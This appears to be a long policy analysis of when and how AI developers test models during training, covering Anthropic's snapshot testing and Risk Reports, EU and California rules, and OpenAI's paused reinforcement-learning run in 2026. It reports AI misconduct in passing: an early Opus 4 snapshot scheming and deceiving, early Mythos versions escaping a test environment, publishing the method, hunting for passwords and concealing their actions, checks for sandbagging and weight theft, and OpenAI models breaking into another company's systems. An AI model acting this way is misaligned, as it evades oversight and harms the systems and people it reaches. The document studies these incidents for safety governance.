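Automated tests take few enough resources to run throughout training. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, saved checkpoints at regular intervals and ran benchmarks on separate machines while training continued. Their reason was commercial, since falling scores usually meant that something was wrong with the data, and the damage could rarely be reversed.

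Tests with people take far more work. In Anthropic's bioweapons trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The internet-only group and the groups using Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 total 24–30 people and as many as 60 days of work, not counting the grading by specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. Repeating the trial for five checkpoints of a single model would take another 80–100 days of participants' work.

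The cost of compute seems manageable by comparison. If preparing each checkpoint cost 1% as much as the training run, the limit Anthropic set for testers in 2023, five checkpoints would add 5%.

Time is the tighter limit in a large run. In the earlier example, a 100-day run uses 15 times the compute of the last model. A 30-day assessment that starts when the run reaches four times the last model's compute finishes on day 57. By then the run has reached 8.5 times that compute, well past a sixfold buffer. The developer can pause training, start the assessment earlier, or rely on automated tests until the slower results come in.

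### The Opus 4 snapshots

Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots". It tested several snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the final release candidates. It generally ran every test on every snapshot, with extended thinking both on and off where possible.

All of these versions had evidently undergone some post-training, so the tests covered the later part of development and not the long pretraining run. This probably didn't matter much for Opus 4. On Epoch AI's speculative estimates, it used 4.4 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so raw compute would have reached the fourfold mark about nine-tenths of the way through the run. A run using thirty times as much compute as the previous model would reach that mark 13% of the way through, and testing only the later snapshots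 would miss most of the growth.

Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. The clearest published example comes from Sonnet 4, which had to train a simulated four-legged robot to move. The final model's best score was 0.35, but an earlier snapshot had scored 1, the alarm level. If Anthropic had tested only the final model, it would have concluded that Sonnet 4 was far from the alarm level.

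On one of the two long virology tasks, the final safety-trained models scored higher than the helpful-only versions, which Anthropic had tested because it expected refusals to hide ability in the others. Testing only helpful-only versions may therefore underestimate what a model can do, because later training may add ability that those versions never had.

Anthropic collected all the scores from every snapshot. Its Frontier Red Team, which runs the dangerous-capability tests, put them in a report, and a separate stress-testing team criticized the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards each model needed, based on the release candidates and the trend during training.

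The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. It scored 0.83 on the first virology task, above the 0.80 threshold, and 0.72 on the second. It beat experts on 17 of 33 bioweapons questions, slightly fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and far below the alarm level of 27. In the human trial, people with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and those with only the internet scored 25%, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic considered an improvement of up to 2.8-fold acceptable and one of 5-fold or more a significant added risk.

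The trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Both averages had a margin of 13 points, so the improvement could have been as low as 1.3-fold or as high as 6.3-fold. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and released it with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. That conclusion was sensible given the margins, and consistent with the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy.

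Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, although the human trial had tested an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. Participants using that snapshot did 1.7 times as well as the control group. The finished model would have had to raise that figure by about 65% to reach the limit of 2.8, so testing the older snapshot was good enough. For Opus 4, an increase of only 11% would have reached the limit. Developers can accept results from an older snapshot when a model is far below a threshold, but they shouldn't rely on them to decide a close case.

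Using the best score from any snapshot is cautious, but it complicates comparisons over time. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable and their scores differ only by chance. The best of the five will on average be a little over one standard error above the true level, and the best of ten will be higher still. A developer that tests more snapshots of each new model than of the last will therefore tend to see scores rise even if capability does not. It would be better to compare averages from the same number of snapshots for a capability-change trigger, and to use the best score for decisions about safeguards.

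### When an early snapshot behaves differently

Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. In situations where deception was useful, the snapshot schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed this largely to a fault that made the snapshot obey harmful instructions from whoever configured it. Early versions of the model would plan terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic fixed the fault over several rounds of training, partly by restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out.

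Apollo didn't repeat its tests on the final model. Anthropic relied on its own tests of similar situations, and believed that the behaviour was now roughly in line with other released models. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* objects that an audit which finds easy problems may have had no time left for hard ones, and that someone should redo it after the fixes. Anthropic's policy required only that it ask outside experts for their views. The objection is strong for behaviour, which a single missing dataset had changed drastically. Ability is usually harder to remove by accident, so an early result on what a model *can* do stays useful for longer than one on what it tends to do.

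### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Eleven months later, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way, but added a check before its own staff could use the model widely (*System Card*, 2026). Early results in training had suggested that the model was very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally on every snapshot | On several snapshots |
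| Human trials and expert questioning | Various snapshots; the Sonnet 4 trial used an earlier one | A helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot |
| Score that counted | All scores from any snapshot | Highest score from any snapshot |
| Check before wide internal use | Tests during training | Tests during training, then a 24-hour review |

For 24 hours, only a small group could use the first version of Mythos that was ready for internal use. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. They replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on dangerous-capability tests, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

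The review missed the worst problems. During later testing and internal use, early versions escaped a test environment when asked to, then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked. They also searched for passwords they weren't supposed to have, and in rare cases hid what they had done. Anthropic found that its automated tests couldn't reproduce the long working sessions in which these problems occurred, and that a one-day limit had led staff to focus on the most obvious failures.

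Rare behaviour is statistically hard to find in a day. The cover-ups occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic's standard automated audit has 2,300 sessions, so if each were no more likely to provoke a cover-up than ordinary use, the audit would have about a 2% chance of including one. The audit is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the real odds were presumably better, but a longer review would still have helped. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour check and to rehearse it on an even earlier snapshot.

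Anthropic ran the slow tests on an older snapshot because they took too long to start only once the final one was ready. It argued that this was safe because the older snapshot and the released model had similar scores on automated tests. The argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker as models improve. Mythos scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's automated tests, and when two snapshots both score that high, the tests can't show whether one is considerably better.

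### Predicting the finished model

A checkpoint test is most useful if its result can be projected to the end of training. Recent studies suggest that such projections work to some extent, but none of the studies measured dangerous capabilities.

*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) tried to predict which partly trained networks in a group would end up best. The networks ahead midway generally stayed ahead in groups of simple networks, but current scores were misleading in more varied groups of image-recognition networks. When the current leaders were kept, the best of them finished an average of 0.064 behind the best network overall. Projecting each network's learning curve and using statistics from its weights cut this gap to 0.0017. A developer that saves many checkpoints can project a curve in the same way, which isn't possible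 with a single checkpoint.

Forecasts of a language model's capabilities also have to account for post-training. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems a model would get better at during reinforcement learning. The best predictor from the pretrained model alone had a correlation of 0.36 with the actual gains for one base model and 0.17 for another. A checkpoint from a different post-training run on the same base model was a better predictor, with median correlations of 0.50 and 0.33. Even a correlation of 0.50 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in gains unexplained.

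This suits a long series of small updates, because each update to a familiar base model resembles earlier ones. It helps least with a very large new run, which produces a base model that nobody has post-trained before. In that case, the developer could post-train an early checkpoint fairly thoroughly, including for reasoning, to see which abilities improve.

Another approach is to use less compute for each measurement. A probe is a small add-on trained to predict from a model's internal workings how well the model will do on a task. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), researchers trained a probe about 15% of the way through a run and used it on the final checkpoint. It scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe needs data from inside the checkpoint it is assessing, so it can't predict how future checkpoints will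 perform. At that accuracy, it could help staff decide when to run a proper test, but it couldn't replace one.

### Sudden gains

Projection fails if an ability appears abruptly. In 2022, Jason Wei of Google and colleagues described abilities that appeared only in larger language models and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement can look sudden.

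The effect is easy to reproduce with a ten-step task in which the model must get every step right and its success on each step is independent of the others.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A tester who scores only complete successes sees almost nothing between 50% and 70%. The score then rises sharply between 80% and 95%, though the model has improved no faster than before.

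The critics are largely right about measurement, but that is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who needs all ten steps gets nothing from a model that manages eight. The danger can therefore rise as steeply as the all-or-nothing score. A score that gives partial credit is useful because it rises earlier. Anthropic's test of evading DNA screening shows how to use both. A model must design fragments of viral DNA that would assemble correctly and also get past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Every Claude model tested in 2025 could do one or the other, but none could do both. A pass-or-fail result would have shown only failure, while the separate scores showed that each part was achievable.

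A capability can jump even when the scoring has no pass mark. Olsson and colleagues used a continuous measure of prediction error and saw in-context learning emerge within roughly a doubling of training data. Jumps can come from the scoring or from the model itself, so testers need both partial scores and fairly closely spaced checkpoints.

Progress can also speed up from one model to the next. Anthropic adapted a method from Ho and colleagues to combine hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score. It found that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the data. Mythos scored higher than expected from the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the gain to particular advances by its human researchers, and warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's capability precisely.

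### Forecasts before a run

A developer can also estimate a model's abilities before training it by fitting a scaling law to small models and extending it to the planned size. Smaller trial runs, like OpenAI's in 2026, can supply some of the data points for the fit. The method has forecast models' prediction error well since at least 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

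METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies writing their first policy, makes such forecasts a condition of training. Before scaling up its leading model, a developer would use test results and scaling laws to make a written case that the next step won't cross a dangerous threshold without the right protections. A third party would have to approve the case, and the developer would stop at the size it allowed. The template still requires a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months.

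To replace a test, a forecast would have to predict much more than prediction error. It would need to cover success on dangerous tasks, after all the post-training the model will get and with the best prompting and tools an attacker could use. It would also have to allow for training methods that the small models never had. And the whole range of likely outcomes, not just the central estimate, would have to be below the threshold. If P is the predicted effective compute of the finished model, e is the factor by which the prediction might be too low, and T is the level at which the model becomes dangerous, the developer needs

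P × e < T.

Ho and colleagues' highest estimate for the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 3.8 times their central one, which suggests an e of 3.8. They based those estimates on the finished models' scores, so a forecast made beforehand would probably be less accurate. Even with e at 3.8, a model predicted to reach a fifth of the dangerous level would pass, because 3.8 times that prediction is 0.76 of the level. A model predicted to reach a third of the level would not pass, because the same multiplication puts it above the level.

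At the time of Opus 4, Anthropic hoped to improve its informal forecasts enough to rely on them when judging risk, which implies that they weren't yet reliable enough.

Forecasts can be useful before they reach that standard, as long as a wrong one does little harm. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, but the company expected that a model released soon afterwards might, and began putting them in place. The safeguards were ready when tests didn't settle whether Opus 4 needed them. If Opus 4 had turned out weaker, Anthropic would have spent money on protection it didn't yet need.

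## Fixed dates: Anthropic's risk reports and the European Union's six-month updates

Anthropic had stopped scheduling tests by compute by the time it published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview. Since February 2026, its policy has instead required it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of the models it has in use. The European Union's code of practice and a California law also set deadlines by calendar time, but their requirements differ.

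### A report every three to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had revised it four times by July. The fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has no compute trigger. The old fourfold rule appears only in its list of past changes, and the only other reference to growth in effective compute is in a footnote that defines a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

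Under version 3.4, each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and conduct up to a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic must include every model that is public on the coverage date. It must also include an internal model if it has decided, by publication, that the model's risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Only two kinds of risk count in this comparison: automated research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with unintended goals could do lasting damage through sabotage. An internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research must always be included.

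A model released the day after a coverage date can therefore wait about seven months for its first Risk Report (30 days until the current report comes out, then six months until the next). Two exceptions shorten the wait after a big improvement:

- If Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new one.
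- If it determines that an internal model's risks of those two kinds significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly" in either case. The 30 days start at the determination, which has no deadline, so staff could use a model for months before anyone decides that it qualifies.

Both exceptions became narrower between versions 3.0 and 3.4. Anthropic at first compared a new public model with those in its latest Risk Report. It now compares the model with any that it has analysed in public, including in a system card, the test results it publishes with a release. Suppose "significantly" means a doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic releases ten updates that each add 15%. Under version 3.0, the fifth update would have needed an analysis, because it had twice the effective compute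 of anything in the last report. Under version 3.4, none of the ten needs one if each has a system card, because each update is then compared with the one before it. Readers still get ten system cards, so they lose less if the cards are thorough, but the policy doesn't specify how thorough an analysis must be to count.

The change for internal models is more worrying. Version 3.0 covered risks from all of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons, but version 3.4 leaves weapons out. A large improvement in biology no longer triggers an analysis of an unreleased model, even though someone could steal the model's weights.

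### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to create agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them isn't strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

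Almost any compute trigger would fail because of that last problem. At 9-fold growth a year, effective compute triples during a six-month trial. If the trial starts after a fourfold rise, the newest model has 12 times the previously tested level of effective compute when the results arrive, which is twice the old sixfold buffer. Even a twofold trigger would use up the whole buffer. But Risk Reports don't make the trial faster, so Anthropic still has to judge new models on quick tests and old studies.

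Anthropic's other reasons were political. Governments had been slow to act, and future models might need protections that no single company could build. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

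These are reasons to soften what happens after a model crosses a threshold. They do much less to explain why Anthropic stopped requiring a test at every fourfold rise, since a company can promise to test even if it can't promise to pause alone. Anthropic's announcement of the new policy doesn't mention that trigger.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company wouldn't keep, and welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency. But the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

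In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the coverage date, writing that a gap of up to a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while". Anthropic had added the gap in version 3.4 so that staff could write a thorough report without working in the latest changes at short notice. It had made a similar trade-off in 2024, when it doubled the testing interval to get better tests. Anthropic's reason for the gap is fair, but a short list of models released since the coverage date would take very little work and show readers how out of date the report was.

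### The first two reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy on 24 February 2026, the same day that wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview began. The report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, so staff were starting to use a stronger model than any the report described. The system card for Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic may still have met its 30-day deadline, because outsiders don't know when it made its determination.

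Anthropic published the second report on 14 August, 171 days after the first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic therefore used almost the full six months between reports and all 30 days allowed between the end of the covered period and publication.

| Model | When it appeared in 2026 | Risk Report due to cover it |
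|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By 10 February | February |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use from 24 February; system card in April | August |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR's pre-release evaluation published 9 June | August |
| Model 2 | Internal only; in use by 15 July | August |
| Claude Opus 5 | Late July | Next report, by 14 February 2027 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR's pre-release evaluation published 1 September | Next report |
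| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | Next report |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | System card dated 9 November | Next report |

Anthropic released Opus 5 shortly after the second report's coverage date, so the report didn't have to discuss it, although people had been using the model for about two weeks when the report came out. The software developer Simon Willison listed Opus 5 among July's topics in his newsletter, whose contents he published on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gives September as the release date of Sonnet 5.5, so up to five months could pass before a report covers that model.

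These models did undergo tests at release. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of what the model could do. It judged the improvement roughly in line with the trend, based partly on additional evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR called both evaluations preliminary.

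The best argument for Risk Reports is Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as an internal model that Anthropic used heavily and had no plans to release. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rule that applied only before a public release would not have covered Model 2. Outsiders learned that the model existed because the policy also covers internal models.

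The second report also disclosed a failure that no test of a model's abilities would have found. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's automatic filters for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. The first report came out nine months into that period, and Anthropic took a less favourable view in the second. Regular reports require staff to check old claims as well as new models, and in this case the check found a serious problem.

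Outside reviews of the reports took much longer to appear. METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, more than ten weeks later. It found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of its staff. By then Mythos Preview's system card was out, and the review didn't apply to that model. Reviews of the August report were similarly delayed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, and METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage date.

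### A threshold met between reports

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic made the announcement in a share prospectus. On 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold and that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line* (2026). On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from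 Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced the crossing. The August report fell within that period, so a fixed date didn't solve the problem. Anthropic needed better measurements to recognize the change.

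The announcement also exposed a gap in the rules on outside review. Anthropic must get an external review if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses this threshold. But the company's determination was about its rate of progress and models it hasn't built yet. If it still believes no current model crosses the threshold, it could argue that its next report doesn't need a review, even though the company as a whole has met the threshold.

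Faster progress also makes a fixed interval riskier. According to AP (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If effective compute had been growing 9-fold a year, for example, doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold a year.

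| Time between reports | Growth at the old pace | Growth at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Seven months, the longest wait for a new model | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |

At the old pace, Anthropic could wait the full six months between reports and remain within a sixfold buffer, but at twice that pace it would need to use the three-month interval. The policy allows either interval and doesn't require Anthropic to publish more often when progress speeds up.

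### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about half as many as GPT-4's.

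The chapter has two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, including while it is still in development, the developer runs lighter tests at what the code calls trigger points. These can be automated, and they don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations. The developer chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in its safety framework. The code suggests basing them on:

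- time
- training compute
- stages of development
- user access
- inference compute, which is how much computation a model uses to produce its answers
- affordances, such as the tools and systems a model can use.

This list covers more of the ways a model can improve than any of the companies' original triggers did. Including inference compute is especially useful because longer thinking can improve a model without further training. But the code sets no numerical thresholds. A developer could choose a twofold or tenfold rise in compute, and the only check is whether the EU's AI Office accepts the justification.

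A full assessment is a longer process in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. The developer must complete this process before putting a model on the EU market. It must also repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, new tools, a serious incident or better testing methods. If it plans to release a change that would undermine the case, it must finish the new assessment first.

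There is also a fixed date. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. It can skip the update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
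- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model whose risks were acceptable. Roughly, this means that it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks and has no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk.

The first and third exceptions suit a long run of small updates, because the developer can show that little has changed using tests that need few resources, but these exceptions are only as reliable as those tests. The second lets a developer avoid assessing a model that is about to be replaced, but releases can be delayed, as Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was. A developer that skips an update in good faith could then go months without a new report or a new model.

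### Signatures and enforcement

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the code's signatories by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

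A regulator with those powers could ask when a developer last ran a lighter test, what triggered it and how much compute the model had used by then. Outsiders can't check these details under the companies' own policies. The public still learns much less than the regulator, because developers send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

### California's summaries of internal use

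The Act's duties apply to models put on the EU market, so a model like Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to sell, may fall outside them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers such models more directly. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer has given the office in writing.

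Three months is a much shorter wait for an internal model than the seven that Anthropic's policy can allow. But a developer can propose a longer interval, and the words "any assessment" mean that it only has to summarize the assessments it has made, without running a new test every three months. It must publish a framework that explains how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if it doesn't follow that framework. How often it tests therefore depends mainly on what it wrote there. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

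### Reporting and testing

| Rule | What is due | New full assessment required? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every three to six months | No | The public, with redactions |
| EU code | Updated report every six months | Yes, unless an exception applies | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No | California's emergency office |

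Anthropic must include evaluation results for every model that a Risk Report covers, but it doesn't have to run those tests within any set period. A developer could therefore meet every reporting deadline with results from an old snapshot of the model. Anthropic can also analyse similar models together, which saves a lot of work on small updates but makes it easier to miss a model that has gained a new ability.

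A duty to test has different gaps from a duty to report. The developer may learn that a model is dangerous and tell nobody outside the company. Tests of a model's abilities also won't reveal that its filters have been off for eleven months, or that staff rely on it far more than they did at the last risk assessment. The EU code comes closest to closing the gaps in both duties, because the six-month report must include the results of a new assessment.

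Models still in training get the least attention. Anthropic doesn't have to report on a model until it is in use, and SB 53's summaries also concern use. Only the EU code requires tests during development, and the developer picks when to run them. A large training run can start and finish between two reports. Anthropic could narrow this gap without bringing back its old trigger. Each Risk Report could give the date of every model's last full assessment, the growth in effective compute since then, and the largest increase Anthropic expects before the next report.

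## A very large run put on hold: OpenAI in August 2026

A developer can also delay a large run until it knows more. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. None of its published rules covered such a delay, so it worked out the terms as it went along.

### From the first alarm to the restart

In July, OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and OpenAI responded by tightening security in its research environment. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The pause affected some of the training for Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

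Separately, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is at that level if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

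OpenAI acted before it was certain, pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

Confirming the result took until 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited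 for that conclusion before adding safeguards, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under the old ones.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI would first use smaller training runs and tests to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment (that the models act as intended and accept human oversight).

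Ten days later, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted what it called "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused", apparently the same run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first alarm.

OpenAI soon followed with smaller releases, and by 26 October it had added GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, the always-on agents it calls dots, and GPT-6.1 Terra to Astra's safety documentation. When it revised some of its alignment tests in September, it also scored Astra on the new versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This was good practice because a change in a test's difficulty could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

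### What the rules required

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This gave the company a reason to restrict work on Astra, but the framework did not include a procedure for holding back a larger run and deciding when to start it.

| Step in 2026 | Basis in the 2025 framework |
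|---|---|
| Safeguards during Astra's development | Required at the Critical level |
| Two-week pause after the July incident | None specific |
| Smaller runs before the largest one | None specific |
| Monitoring of training, with 30-minute deadlines | Safeguards required at Critical; OpenAI chose the design and deadlines |
| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | Safeguards required at Critical; OpenAI chose the tests |

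The framework's checkpoint rule, which depends on OpenAI's own forecasts, wouldn't have settled the matter either. It can trigger a test during a run, but it doesn't require evidence from a smaller run first.

OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on safeguards, with oversight from a committee of the board. In August 2026, there was a dispute over whether the company still had its preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, while the company said that the team remained.

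### Smaller runs before the large one

The main advantage of this method is that a developer can learn from a smaller model before it creates the most capable one. If a planned run would raise effective compute 30-fold, the developer could first train and test a model with a 5.5-fold increase. The large run would then be another 5.5-fold step, and both steps would be within a sixfold buffer.

A developer that tests between runs, rather than during one, can wait for the results before starting the next run. The model then doesn't improve during testing, so the buffer doesn't have to cover any growth in that period.

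If methods stay the same, the 5.5-fold run takes about 18% as much compute as the 30-fold one. Two intermediate runs, at 3.1-fold and 9.7-fold, would reduce each step to about threefold but together take 43% as much compute as the large run. Using checkpoints of the large run instead could save most of that compute. But a separate small run can reveal a fault in the security or the training tasks before the developer exposes a stronger model to it.

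Small runs can still miss rare behaviour, even if their average results predict the large run well, which is uncertain. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions. A small run with 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including a case, while a run with thirty times as many sessions has a 95% chance. The developer could therefore see nothing wrong in the small run and still expect to see the behaviour in the large one, although the model's tendency hasn't changed.

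OpenAI had encouraging evidence about Astra. In one set of tests, designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But on 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The held run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI also had to assume that further reinforcement learning wouldn't undo the good behaviour.

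It is harder to tell how much the smaller runs contributed to the decision to restart. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. On 1 September, it said it had restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and it didn't present the smaller runs' results as the basis for that decision. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs while the large one was under way, so size was not the only thing that determined which runs could proceed.

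OpenAI hasn't published the size of the held run, the sizes of the smaller ones, or the results the smaller ones needed. The large run might have been twice or thirty times as big as the last, and an outsider couldn't use the August decision to predict which future run OpenAI would hold back. The company could have kept sensitive details private and still published the ratio between the runs' sizes and a pass mark for each alignment test.

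Still, holding the run was better than finishing it on schedule and then testing the model. OpenAI accepted what it described as great cost and delay to its research, while its competitors were free to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. Neither company was stopping development altogether.

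### Monitoring during training

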